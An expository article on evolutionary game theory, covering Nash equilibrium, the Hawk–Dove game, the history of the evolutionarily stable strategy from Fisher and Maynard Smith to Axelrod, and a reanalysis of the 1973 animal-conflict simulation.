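# Evolutionary game theory: strategies carried by populations in place of players who choose

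## What game theory assumes about players, and what the population model puts in their place

Evolutionary game theory uses mathematical models to study how behaviour spreads through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on how everyone else behaves. It grew out of ordinary game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on more than one party, such as two firms setting prices in the same market. Ordinary game theory explains the result by assuming that each party works out what the other will do and chooses accordingly. Evolutionary game theory uses the same games without assuming this reasoning. An individual has a strategy roughly as it has an eye colour, without choosing it, and the strategies that do well become more common.

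Most of the older theory's vocabulary survives the change, so it comes first.

### Games and equilibria

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, set out the definition of a game that the rest of the subject builds on. There is a set of players. Each player has a finite list of *pure strategies*, a strategy being a complete rule for how to behave in the game. Each player also has a payoff function, which gives a number, the *payoff*, for every combination of strategies that the players might adopt. With two players, a table can hold all of this. Here is one of Nash's own small examples, with the first player's payoff on the left in each cell:

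| | Second player: α | Second player: β |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: a** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **First player: b** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Suppose the first player plays a and the second plays α. The first gets 1 and would get −4 by switching to b. The second gets 2 and would get −4 by switching to β. The pair (a, α) is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. The pair (b, β) is also a Nash equilibrium.

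The game has a third equilibrium, in which both players use a *mixed strategy*. A mixed strategy plays each of several pure strategies with a set probability, and its payoff is the resulting average. If the second player plays α with probability 3/8 and β with probability 5/8, then a earns the first player 3/8 − 5/8 = −1/4, and b earns −12/8 + 10/8 = −1/4. The first player therefore gains nothing by favouring either one. If the first player plays a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 3/4, α and β also earn the second player equal payoffs, so the two mixtures form an equilibrium. Nash proved that a player in any equilibrium uses only pure strategies that earn the most available against the other players' strategies, so any strategies that a player mixes must earn the same. He also proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may mix.

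### What the classical player has to know

In classical game theory, a player exists apart from the game, has preferences and beliefs, and could play a different one. The player knows the options, has some view of what the others will do, and gives the best reply to it. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held when Nash received his Nobel prize, quotes his doctoral thesis on this interpretation of an equilibrium, in which rational players who know the game's full structure play it once. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

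Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, call a player rational who maximises utility (a number that stands for how much the player wants an outcome) given the player's beliefs, which need not be true. In the table above, a first player who is sure the second will play β, and so plays b, is rational even if the second player, equally sure of a, plays α and both lose. Rationality therefore covers only the first of the two requirements that the encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory* gives for Nash equilibrium: each action is optimal given the player's beliefs, and the beliefs are correct.

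In his thesis, Nash argues that the players' beliefs should be correct, and Kuhn and colleagues reproduce the argument. He supposes that there is a single rational prediction of how people will play, and that the players can work it out. If knowing the prediction gave some player a reason to act otherwise, the prediction would defeat itself, so it has to be an equilibrium. The reasoning holds, but the conclusion depends mostly on the supposition that such a prediction exists and that the players can find it.

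Aumann and Brandenburger showed that two players' conjectures, the probabilities each assigns to the other's actions, form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both payoff functions, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational. With three or more players, they must also have started from the same probabilities and differ only because they have different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, meaning that all know them, all know that all know them, and so on.

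One of their examples shows what goes wrong otherwise. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Each thinks the other equally likely to show either side. A third player, Matt, can take a sure 2 or bet on a match, which pays 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ. If the two coins were independent, the bet would be worth 3/2 and Matt would take the 2, as he does in the game's only equilibrium. But Matt's private information can lead him to put the chance of a match at three quarters. The bet is then worth 9/4, and he takes it. The players are then not in equilibrium, even though all three are rational and know it, each knows the others' conjectures, and they agree about the odds for each coin taken separately.

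These theorems give conditions under which beliefs are right, but do not explain how players would come to meet them. Aumann and Brandenburger call their approach descriptive and do not claim that the theorems explain this. They acknowledge that knowing what someone else thinks is a lot to ask. Their example of how it might happen is a woman buying a car who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain. The example depends on a large population of customers whose past behaviour the salesman can count.

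The other difficulty is that a game can have several equilibria. In Nash's table, (a, α) and (b, β) are both equilibria, but the first player does better at (b, β) and the second at (a, α). Nash remarked that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" (a, α), without giving details. A possible reason is that b and β each risk a loss of 4 if the other player does not choose the matching strategy. A cautious player might avoid them for that reason, but the definition of equilibrium does not take caution into account.

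Bargaining makes the problem worse. In a game Nash used to study it, two people state their demands at the same moment. Each gets what they asked for if the demands are compatible; otherwise, both get the disagreement outcome. Suppose they are dividing $100 in whole dollars and both get nothing if their demands total more than $100. All 101 exact splits, from 0 and 100 to 100 and 0, are then equilibria, so a player who reasons flawlessly from the rules still does not know what to ask for. The argument in the thesis assumed that a single rational prediction exists and relied on that premise to make the players' beliefs correct. A game with many equilibria removes the premise, so the two difficulties are closely connected.

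### Taking the player out

The same thesis gives another interpretation of equilibrium, which Nash called mass-action. It assumes a large population of people for each position in the game, with one member drawn at random from each whenever the game is played. These people need not know the game's structure or be capable of complex reasoning. They only learn from experience how well the various pure strategies do. If the frequencies of the strategies are stable, and people have learned to use only the strategies that do best, then the frequencies satisfy the condition for an equilibrium. Nash's participants still observe the results and choose what works. The biological version removes that as well, through a series of substitutions.

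In classical game theory a player selects a strategy from a list, whereas in the population model an individual carries a strategy it has inherited or copied. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein, in their contribution to Kuhn and colleagues, describe the strategies of animals and plants as behavioural programs that pass genetically from one generation to the next, with no deliberation involved. A strategy is still a complete rule for behaviour, such as "attack if the other is smaller, otherwise wait", and it can be as elaborate as one likes.

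The population model also measures payoffs in fitness instead of utility. In the preface to *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, Maynard Smith (1982) points out that game theory needs a single scale for very different outcomes, such as money, the risk of death and the pleasures of a clear conscience. For humans that scale is utility, which he found "a somewhat artificial and uncomfortable concept". In biology, Darwinian fitness, roughly the expected number of surviving offspring, already provides one. He gives this as one reason why game theory had turned out to fit biology more readily than economics.

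The advantage is smaller outside biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that the "evolution" in these models may be cultural, meaning a change in beliefs and norms, and that the payoffs then need another interpretation. In general, a payoff counts as fitness when it determines how fast the strategy is copied, and in a cultural case the modeller has to show that it does.

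Inheritance and fitness allow copying to replace choice. A classical player who learns that b does better than a switches to b. In the simplest population model individuals never switch, but those who carry b leave more copies, so b becomes more common in the next generation. Among people, imitating those who do well can have the same effect. The *replicator dynamics*, covered in their own section, are the equation for this process in its simplest form. In the opening pages of his book, as quoted on the Wikiquote page *John Maynard Smith*, Maynard Smith writes that "population dynamics and stability" replace the criterion of rationality, and that fitness replaces self-interest.

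A classical player needs probabilities for what the opponent will do. In the population model, those probabilities are the *population state*, the list of shares of the population that carry each strategy. If a third of the population carries a strategy and individuals meet at random, the chance of meeting it is one third. The model doesn't have to assume that beliefs are correct, because it contains none. Jörgen Weibull, the economist who presented the mass-action reading at the Nobel seminar, observes that a population state is formally the same object as a set of mixed strategies and gives each pure strategy the same expected payoff. Nash's mathematics therefore carries over unchanged.

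The population model assumes that the population is large, that its members meet at random, and that the game is played repeatedly, so it does not apply to a game that happens only once. The result also depends on which strategies are present at the start. Weibull shows that, for a wide class of processes in which people imitate strategies already in use, a population that starts with every strategy present and settles down must settle at a Nash equilibrium, though it may never settle down. Imitation cannot introduce a strategy that is missing at the start, so a population that lacks one can settle at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. The next game is an example.

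### Hawks and Doves

The standard example is the Hawk–Dove game, which Maynard Smith and the geneticist George Price analysed in 1973. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, two individuals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk attacks until it is injured or its opponent backs down. A Dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. When two Hawks meet, they are equally likely to be injured, and injury reduces fitness by C, so each expects (V − C)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes all of V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get V/2 each.

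With V = 2 and C = 6, the payoffs to the individual named on the left are:

| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

These are changes to the fitness the animal would otherwise have had, so −2 does not mean a negative number of offspring.

Let x be the share of Hawks. A Hawk earns −2x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − 4x on average, and a Dove earns 1 − x. When one animal in ten is a Hawk, Hawks earn 1.6 and Doves earn 0.9, so the share of Hawks grows. When half are Hawks, Hawks earn 0 and Doves earn 0.5, so the share of Hawks shrinks. The two payoffs are equal when 2 − 4x = 1 − x, which gives x = 1/3. For any V below C, they are equal at x = V/C.

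Classical analysis also arrives at 1/3, but by a different route. Two reasoning players who each play Hawk with probability 1/3 are in equilibrium, each with an expected payoff of 2/3. But a player facing such an opponent gets 2/3 from Hawk, from Dove and from any mixture of them, so has no particular reason to choose 1/3. John Harsanyi raises this weakness of mixed equilibria at the seminar. In the population, the share of Hawks returns to 1/3 without any individual needing a reason to play it, because Hawks do worse when there are too many of them and better when there are too few.

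The Stanford entry mistakenly states that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. One player as Hawk and the other as Dove is an equilibrium, since switching would reduce the Hawk's payoff from 2 to 1 and the Dove's from 0 to −2. *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, a set of University of Helsinki lecture notes from 2011, makes the same point for any prize smaller than the cost of injury. The game does lack an equilibrium in which both players use the same pure strategy. In a single population whose members have nothing to tell them apart, the roles of Hawk and Dove can't be assigned to different sides, so only the mixed equilibrium remains.

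In a population of Doves only, every member earns 1, and nothing changes because there are no Hawks to copy. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because a single Hawk would earn 2. If one appears by mutation, its descendants multiply until they make up a third of the population, at which point Hawks and Doves both earn 2/3. Selection favours the fitter strategy at every step, yet the average payoff falls by a third.

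The average payoff is 1 − 3x², where x is the share of Hawks. The loss comes from meetings between Hawks, which make up x² of all meetings and leave each participant 3 worse off than in a meeting between Doves. When a Hawk meets a Dove, it takes the 1 that the Dove would have had, so their total payoff is the same as that of two Doves. At x = 1/3, one meeting in nine is between Hawks. The average would be highest with no Hawks, but selection acts on the difference between Hawk and Dove payoffs, which favours Hawks when x is below 1/3.

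Biologists had for some time expected the mean fitness of a population to rise. Ronald Fisher had shown that, under certain assumptions about heredity, it rises until it reaches a maximum. Selten and Hammerstein recount how, in the 1960s, the population geneticist P. A. P. Moran found cases in which it falls even when individuals do not affect one another's success, because sexual reproduction breaks up good combinations of genes. Among the Hawks and Doves, mean fitness falls without sexual reproduction, since offspring are exact copies of their parent.

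## How game theory went into biology and came back to economics

Biologists replaced players who choose with inherited strategies, but they borrowed less from game theory than the shared vocabulary suggests. The economists who later adopted the biologists' version borrowed a good deal more. *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) traces both transfers from paper to paper.

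### Sex ratios and species at play

The biological theory relies on the idea that a trait's success can depend on how common it is, which did not come from game theory. In 1930 Fisher used this idea to explain why the sexes should be about equally numerous. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many offspring between them as the females do. If 20 males and 80 females produce 160 young, each male has 8 on average and each female 2. Parents who produce mostly sons will then have more grandchildren, and the tendency to produce sons spreads until males are no longer scarce. When males are more common, parents who produce mostly daughters have more grandchildren. Fisher concluded that the ratio settles when parents as a whole put equal effort into each sex, so if a son took twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, there would be half as many sons.

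Fisher also knew some game theory. In 1934 he had worked out how to play the card game Le Her by randomising, choosing the mixture whose worst result is as good as possible, a rule game theorists call *maximin*. In 1958 he proposed a different use for the theory, suggesting in little more than a paragraph that a whole species could play a mixed strategy against other species by containing several forms in set proportions. This might explain why some butterflies that mimic other species come in more than one form.

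The geneticist Richard Lewontin, apparently unaware of Fisher's note, worked out a similar idea in 1961. In his version a population plays against nature, and its payoff is its probability of survival. Suppose a population of only type A survives a wet period with probability 0.9 and a dry one with probability 0.3, a population of only type B survives them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.8, and a mixed population gets the weighted average. A population that is two-fifths A and three-fifths B then survives with probability 0.6 in either weather, while the probability can fall to 0.3 for A alone and 0.4 for B alone. No other mixture guarantees as much as 0.6.

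Few population biologists followed Lewontin. Grüne-Yanoff suggests that many of them thought contests between populations relied on group selection, the idea that traits spread because they benefit the group. That idea was going out of favour in the 1960s. Lewontin himself lost faith in the approach, partly because he could not make his model fit the way genes separate and recombine in sexual reproduction.

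The line of work that lasted ran from Fisher's sex ratios through the biologist W. D. Hamilton. In 1967 Hamilton considered parasites whose young mate close to where they hatch, so that brothers compete for mates. This changes Fisher's answer, as a simplified case shows. Two mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one host, the young mate there, and only the mated daughters leave. Let x be the share of sons in one mother's brood and y the share in the other's. The first mother passes on her genes through her daughters and through her sons' matings, and her success per egg is 1 − 2x + 2x/(x + y). If both mothers produce half sons, each scores 1. If one mother cuts her share of sons to a quarter while the other stays at a half, the first scores 7/6, because she has more daughters and her sons still find plenty of mates. When both produce a quarter sons, each scores 3/2 and neither can gain by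 changing.

This is a Nash equilibrium, though Hamilton did not call it one. He called such a strategy "unexploitable" and kept "unbeatable" for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. He also pointed out that the players would not need foresight, since two naive players would find the quarter by trial and error.

### Why animals hold back in fights

Maynard Smith came to game theory by refereeing a paper that George Price had sent to *Nature*, "Antlers, intraspecific combat and altruism". The journal accepted it in February 1969 on condition that Price shorten it, but he never sent it back, and the manuscript no longer survives. Nobody knows what led Price to game theory, though he had been in touch with Hamilton since 1964.

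In an interview recorded in 1997, Web of Stories' *Developing the Evolutionary Stable Strategy theory*, Maynard Smith recalls that he then read, during a stay in Chicago, what he thinks was the first chapter of *Games and Decisions*, the 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, "just to get the notation". He worked out a condition for a strategy to be stable in a population and tried it on Price's problem. When he wanted to cite Price, he found nothing in the indexes of *Nature*. He got an address in London from the journal and, as he remembers it, had to go and bang on the door. His own essay on the subject appeared in 1972, before the joint paper, which spent a long time with referees.

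Biologists wanted to explain why animals of the same species so seldom injure each other badly when they fight. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, begin with male snakes that wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash their antlers together but hold off when a rival turns and exposes its side. The Arabian oryx has horns that point so far backwards that two males have to kneel with their heads between their knees to fight with them. Since the winner gains mates or territory, one would expect selection to produce better weapons and fights to the death.

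The accepted explanation, given by the biologist Julian Huxley among others, was that unrestrained fighting would injure so many animals that the species would suffer. Maynard Smith and Price objected that this seems to rely on group selection. Suppose all the males in a population wrestle, and one is born with a tendency to bite. He wins his fights, mates more often and passes the tendency on. The population may be worse off, but he still has an advantage over the wrestlers around him. Group selection could preserve restraint only if groups of wrestlers replaced dying groups of biters faster than biting spread within each group. Maynard Smith and Price did not rule this out, but thought it likely only in rather special circumstances. They looked instead for a reason why restraint would benefit the individual.

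Their answer was retaliation. An animal that fights by the conventions but hits back when its opponent turns dangerous puts whoever starts dangerous fighting at risk of injury. An animal that retreats unhurt may have other chances to mate. They tested this with computer simulations of contests, in which all-out fighters did badly. The result depends on those later chances, because all-out fighting would be the best strategy if an animal had only one fight in its life and losing it were as bad as a serious injury. The Hawk–Dove game, which Maynard Smith remembered inventing in Chicago during the Vietnam War, is a simpler treatment of the same problem. The 1973 simulation includes a Hawk, but its peaceable strategy is called Mouse.

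### What the biologists took

Maynard Smith and Price wrote that they had derived their central concept, the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, partly from game theory and partly from the work of Hamilton and the ecologist Robert MacArthur on the sex ratio. Grüne-Yanoff's history emphasizes the work on the sex ratio. He finds that the more a biologist knew about game theory, the less he influenced the evolutionary version. Fisher spent most of his 1958 note establishing his own record as a game theorist, and Lewontin had studied the standard works closely. Maynard Smith, the most influential of the three, made several mistakes about the classical theory in a 1972 essay. For instance, he wrote that its greatest success was with games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, although game theorists had by then done a great deal on other games. He said in the same essay that he wanted "mainly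 the concept of payoff-matrix" from the theory.

Maynard Smith needed only the payoff matrix, or table of payoffs, from classical game theory, because the theory's other concepts concern what a player should choose and his models had no players making choices.

Selten gave a different account at the Nobel seminar. He and Hammerstein described the move from social science to biology as an extremely successful transfer based on the concept of Nash equilibrium. Grüne-Yanoff replies that this is "not literally correct". He finds no evidence that Hamilton, Price or Maynard Smith had read Nash's papers or learned of them from other writers. In his 1972 essay, Maynard Smith contrasts his stability condition with maximin and mentions no equilibrium concept for games where the players' interests are not directly opposed.

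Missing citations don't prove that the biologists hadn't heard of Nash equilibrium, and both Hamilton and Maynard Smith had used Luce and Raiffa's book. But the idea was easier to miss then than it would be now. Giocoli (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium*, notes that Guillermo Owen's widely used game theory textbook, which runs to more than three hundred pages, mentions it on only two. Selten and Hammerstein also concede, in Kuhn and colleagues, that Maynard Smith and Price did not at first know how their concept related to Nash's. The claim about Nash equilibrium is logically correct, since an evolutionarily stable strategy is always a best reply to itself, but it is wrong as an account of how the biologists arrived at their concept.

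### The return through Axelrod

Another group of biologists had been using game theory to explain why unrelated animals help each other. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 1971 Robert Trivers argued that animals that can return favours are in exactly this position. He also reported Hamilton's suggestion that if each individual carries one strategy for life and the payoffs are fitness, a few egoists cannot spread among many altruists, and a few altruists cannot spread among many egoists.

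The theory began its return to the social sciences with the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who had read Trivers. In 1980 he reported a computer tournament in which submitted programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another repeatedly. The winner was TIT-FOR-TAT, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move. To test whether the win depended on which programs were entered, Axelrod ran further rounds in which a program's share of the field depended on its earlier success, and TIT-FOR-TAT took over. He then used analysis instead of simulation to ask whether other strategies could invade a population of TIT-FOR-TAT players, and proposed that it might be evolutionarily stable. Strictly it is not, because a strategy that always cooperates does as well among TIT-FOR-TAT players as they do and can spread by chance. Axelrod also adopted the biological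 assumption that an individual's average payoff is proportional to its number of offspring. Richard Dawkins later put him in touch with Hamilton, with whom he wrote a biological paper in 1981.

Many economists criticised or ignored Axelrod's tournament, partly because it relied on simulation, but the pioneering economic work on evolutionary games often cites him. The game theorist Ken Binmore had strong reservations about Axelrod's work but credited him with drawing attention to evolution as a way of selecting among equilibria.

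### What the economists wanted

Economists turned to the evolutionary theory because they were dissatisfied with the classical one, particularly with how much it required players to know and reason out. By the late 1980s, work on the conditions for Nash equilibrium had shown how demanding those requirements were. Binmore observed that insects can hardly be said to think, so if game theory predicts their behaviour, rationality cannot be so crucial to it. In 1986 the mathematician Immanuel Bomze proved that evolutionarily stable strategies, and states that are stable under the dynamics, correspond to Nash equilibria. Economists could therefore keep the Nash equilibrium and replace only its justification. At the seminar Weibull compared this to Milton Friedman's defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit, which was that firms that don't will not survive.

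The argument needs some process that makes successful strategies more common among people. Grüne-Yanoff complains that most economists took this process for granted. They either said, as Axelrod had, that strategies multiply through the offspring of the people who carry them, or spoke of "cultural selection" without saying what was being copied or how. Binmore appealed to memes, Dawkins's term for units of culture that spread from person to person, but this did not supply the missing evidence. The biologists, by contrast, had tied their models to particular animals. Hamilton, for example, listed 22 species to which his sex-ratio argument might apply.

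Economists also hoped that evolutionary game theory would help them with equilibria that seemed unreasonable. Eric van Damme, another speaker at the seminar, gives an example based on Nash's table in the previous section. Suppose that the first player now moves first and the second sees the move. In one equilibrium, the first plays a because the second plans to answer any move with α, which would give the first −4 for playing b. But if the first did play b, the second would get −1 from α and 1 from β, so the threat is not credible. Theorists had devised many rules for excluding such equilibria, but these assumed that players did more and more reasoning. In a population, if even a few individuals play b by mistake or mutation, those who answer with α do worse than those who answer with β. The hope was only partly fulfilled. By 1997 it was clear that many games of interest to economists have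 no evolutionarily stable strategy, and the economist Larry Samuelson was warning his colleagues that they would have to do more than borrow biologists' techniques.

Robert Sugden had kept more distance from biology from the start. In a 1986 book he used evolutionary stability to explain how conventions of property and reciprocity can arise among self-interested people without anyone designing them. His individuals begin with guesses about how others will act, try things out and revise their expectations, rather than breeding. Such conventions can favour some people arbitrarily. There is a parallel among animals. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) recalls finding with Geoff Parker that being the first to occupy a territory can settle a contest without a fight, even when the owner neither values the territory more nor is more likely to win.

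Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari took a different approach in 1992, letting people choose rationally but making their preferences the thing that evolves. Grüne-Yanoff illustrates it with this game, in which the payoffs are fitness:

| | Second player: L | Second player: R |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: T** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **First player: B** | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |

T earns the first player more than B against either reply. The second player therefore expects T and answers R, and the first gets 4. Now suppose the first player prefers to play B and the second can see this. The second answers L, and the first gets 5. A preference that doesn't match a player's actual payoffs can thus spread because of how others respond to it. If the second player could not see the preference, the advantage would disappear.

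### The passage in Nash's thesis

Economists took from biology an interpretation of equilibrium that Nash had already given in his 1950 thesis, the mass-action interpretation. It assumes that participants in different positions do not collaborate, so the probability that a given combination of strategies meets is the product of their frequencies. These frequencies act like the probabilities in a mixed strategy, although no participant needs to randomise.

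Hardly anyone knew of this. Nash left it out of his published papers, and when Kuhn asked him why at the seminar, he could not remember. He said that his thesis adviser had changed the form of the thesis, and that the version for the *Annals of Mathematics* was the part that could pass as a mathematical paper. Weibull told Grüne-Yanoff that he read the passage aloud at a meeting near Vienna in 1993 to about a hundred people, many of them game theorists, and that none of them recognised it as Nash's.

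Unlike the biologists' version, Nash's has a separate population for each position, so in the Hawk–Dove game one population can be all Hawks and the other all Doves. Nash also assumed that the frequencies were stable, without showing that they would become so. He cautioned, in a passage that Blume (1995) quotes in *Population Games*, that one can expect only an approximate equilibrium, because the information, people's use of it and the stability of the frequencies will all be imperfect.

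According to Blume, the relation between populations and equilibrium is more complicated than Nash's remarks suggest. In part of one of his examples, row players choose U or M and column players choose R or C. If most column players choose R, the row players' better reply is M, so they switch to it. The column players' better reply to M is C, so they switch too. The row players then do better with U and switch back, and the column players return to R, their better reply to U. There is an equilibrium with each population split half and half, but players who keep switching to the best reply do not stay there. They have the experience Nash assumed, but the frequencies of their strategies never become stable, as he also assumed they would.

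## The evolutionarily stable strategy

In Blume's example an equilibrium exists, but the two populations never settle at it, so being an equilibrium is not enough to make a population state last. Maynard Smith and Price proposed a stricter test. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly every member of a population carries it, a few mutants carrying any other strategy leave fewer copies on average than the rest of the population.

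### Incumbents and mutants

Call the common strategy I and the mutant strategy J, and write E(I, J) for the payoff that I earns against J. Suppose that mutants make up a small share ε of the population and that individuals meet at random. Each individual then meets a mutant with probability ε and an incumbent, a carrier of I, with probability 1 − ε. The average payoffs are:

- I earns (1 − ε)E(I, I) + εE(I, J)
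- J earns (1 − ε)E(J, I) + εE(J, J)

When ε is very small, nearly every meeting is with an incumbent, so the first half of each line decides the matter. If E(I, I) is greater than E(J, I), incumbents do better and the mutants die out. If it is smaller, the mutants spread. If the two are equal, the first halves cancel, and incumbents do better only if E(I, J) is greater than E(J, J). A strategy I is therefore an *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS) if it meets two conditions against every other strategy J:

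- The equilibrium condition: E(I, I) is at least as great as E(J, I).
- The stability condition: if E(I, I) and E(J, I) are equal, E(I, J) is greater than E(J, J).

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, explained the definition in this way, by splitting a population into two shares. The 1973 paper contained both conditions, but it opened with a looser version, in which a strategy is an ESS if no mutant would have higher fitness. That version ignores ties, which caused a problem in the paper's main example.

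The Hawk–Dove game illustrates the stability condition. With V = 2 and C = 6, every strategy earns 2/3 against an opponent that plays Hawk with probability 1/3, so any mutant does as well against that mixture as the mixture does against itself. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with probability m, the incumbent earns 3(m − 1/3)² more than the mutant earns against its own kind, which is positive unless m is 1/3. A pure Hawk earns −2 against another Hawk, while the incumbent earns −2/3 on average against one. The mixture is therefore an ESS, whether each animal randomises or a third of them are always Hawks. Another section covers this distinction.

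The equilibrium condition alone makes I a best reply to itself, so every ESS is a Nash equilibrium in which both sides play the same strategy. In a *strict* Nash equilibrium, any player who alone changes strategy does worse. If both sides play the same strategy in such an equilibrium, that strategy is an ESS, because no mutant can do as well against it. The Hawk–Dove mixture is an ESS but not a strict equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a game with a Nash equilibrium that is not an ESS. Two players of S1 earn 2 each, and every other pair earns 1 each. If everyone plays S2, nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. But a mutant S1 earns as much as everyone else when it meets S2 and more when it meets another S1, so S1 can take over.

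An ESS is guaranteed to resist mutants only while they are rare. Suppose two A players earn 2 each when they meet, two B players earn 1 each, and an A and a B earn nothing. In a population of Bs, a single A earns nothing while the Bs earn 1, so B is an ESS. But if As make up a share ε of the population, they earn 2ε on average and Bs earn 1 − ε, so As do better once ε exceeds one third. A is also an ESS, so the strategy that takes over depends on the initial shares of A and B.

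The one-third threshold is an invasion barrier. A strategy has a *uniform* invasion barrier if a single threshold above zero protects it from every possible mutant. Josef Hofbauer and colleagues proved in 1979 that, in games of this kind, a strategy is an ESS exactly when it has a uniform invasion barrier. This needed proof because the two conditions allow each mutant its own threshold, and with infinitely many mixed strategies, those thresholds might have come arbitrarily close to zero. They also proved both equivalent to *local superiority*, which means that I earns more against any strategy close to it than that strategy earns against itself. Local superiority can be defined without mutants or their population shares, and it is the key to proving that a population slightly disturbed from an ESS returns to it under the replicator dynamics. Some states to which populations return in this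 way are not ESSs.

### The 1973 simulation

Maynard Smith and Price modelled a fight as a series of alternating moves. On each move an animal could use conventional tactics, use dangerous ones or retreat, letting the other win. Each dangerous move had a one in ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and an injured animal always retreated. They programmed five strategies. Mouse never fights dangerously and retreats at once from an opponent that does. Hawk always fights dangerously. Bully attacks an opponent that fights conventionally, but switches to conventional tactics if the opponent hits back and retreats if it hits back again. Retaliator fights conventionally and answers a dangerous move with another. Prober-Retaliator does the same, but one time in twenty it attacks unprovoked, and it keeps attacking if the opponent does not hit back.

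Five strategies make fifteen possible pairings, counting each strategy against itself. The computer ran 2,000 contests of each. Winning earned 60 points, a serious injury cost 100, and every scratch cost 2. Uninjured animals also earned up to 20 points for time saved in a short contest. The averages were:

| | Meets Retaliator | Meets Prober-Retaliator | Meets Mouse | Meets Bully | Meets Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
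| **Retaliator** | 29.0 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 57.1 | −22.3 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | 26.9 | 21.9 | 56.7 | 59.4 | −20.1 |
| **Mouse** | 29.0 | 17.2 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| **Bully** | 11.9 | 11.2 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 4.9 |
| **Hawk** | −18.1 | −18.9 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −19.5 |

In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, nearly every opponent is a Hawk, so the Hawk column shows how each strategy would do. Hawks earn −19.5, but Bullies earn 4.9 and Mice 19.5, so Hawk is not an ESS. Mouse and Bully are not ESSs either, because other strategies earn more than they do in their own columns. Among Prober-Retaliators, a Retaliator earns 23.1 and a Prober-Retaliator earns 21.9, which is why Maynard Smith and Price called Prober-Retaliator "almost an ESS".

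In the Retaliator column, Retaliators and Mice both earn 29.0, and no strategy earns more. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS "since no other strategy does better, though Mouse does equally well". That satisfies their loose definition. Under the exact definition, which comes later in the same paper, a tie means that Retaliator must also earn more against Mouse than Mouse earns against itself. Both payoffs are 29.0 in the Mouse column, so Retaliator is not an ESS. The two strategies tie because neither attacks first, and it therefore makes no difference that Retaliator would hit back.

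Retaliator meets a weaker standard called *neutral stability*, under which a mutant that does as well against the incumbents as they do against each other must do no better against its own kind than they do against it. In any mixture of Retaliators and Mice everyone earns 29.0, so selection neither removes Mice nor favours them, and their share changes by chance, which biologists call *genetic drift*. Drift matters because Mice make the population easier to invade. If a share m are Mice, a Prober-Retaliator earns 56.7m + 26.9(1 − m), which is more than 29.0 once m passes 7%. A Bully can invade when about a quarter are Mice, and a Hawk when nearly half are. Maynard Smith and Price gave the 7% figure and added that young, old, sick and injured animals may behave like Mice whatever their genes, so a real population might pass 7% without any drift.

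The takeover may not last. Among Prober-Retaliators, Mice earn 17.2 against the incumbents' 21.9, so their numbers fall. Once Mice make up less than about 4% of the population, probing loses more than it gains and Retaliators come back. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) described a similar cycle in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, after reanalysing the game with a simplified payoff table. They fixed only the order of the payoffs, assuming that the prize raises a contestant's payoff, wasted time lowers it and injury lowers it more. If the prize is worth more than the time the two contestants waste, their population settles on Retaliators but remains open to Mice. If it is worth less, a mixture of Bullies and Retaliators is stable, and drift does not upset it.

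Zeeman's *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* raises a larger problem for the 1973 conclusion. Zeeman, a mathematician, wanted results that survive small changes in the payoffs, and a result that depends on an exact tie does not. In a four-strategy version of the game, he found that removing this fragility makes Retaliator properly stable but also produces a second stable state made up of Hawks and Bullies. The 1973 averages already contain such a state. If 57.6% of the population are Hawks and the rest Bullies, both earn 20.4, while Mice would earn 19.5, Prober-Retaliators 13.6 and Retaliators 11.4. This mixture is the only strategy in the table, pure or mixed, that meets both conditions. Its lead over Mouse is less than a point, so a slightly different set of random numbers might have removed it.

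Maynard Smith and Price overstated their result when they said that the simulation "emphatically" showed the superiority of limited war. A population of Retaliators can keep Hawks from spreading, which was enough for their main purpose, to show that restraint could evolve without group selection. But a population that starts with Hawks and Bullies can remain a mix of the two.

### Ties in other games

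TIT-FOR-TAT is not evolutionarily stable against unconditional cooperators, just as Retaliator is not against Mice. In Axelrod's tournament, each round gave 3 points to both players for mutual cooperation and 1 to both for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and its opponent got 0. If a match lasts ten rounds on average and nobody knows which will be the last, two TIT-FOR-TAT players score 30 each. An unconditional cooperator also scores 30, whether it meets TIT-FOR-TAT or its own kind, so it ties on both conditions for stability. A player who always defects scores 14 against TIT-FOR-TAT but 50 against an unconditional cooperator, so it averages more than 30 once unconditional cooperators make up more than four ninths of the population.

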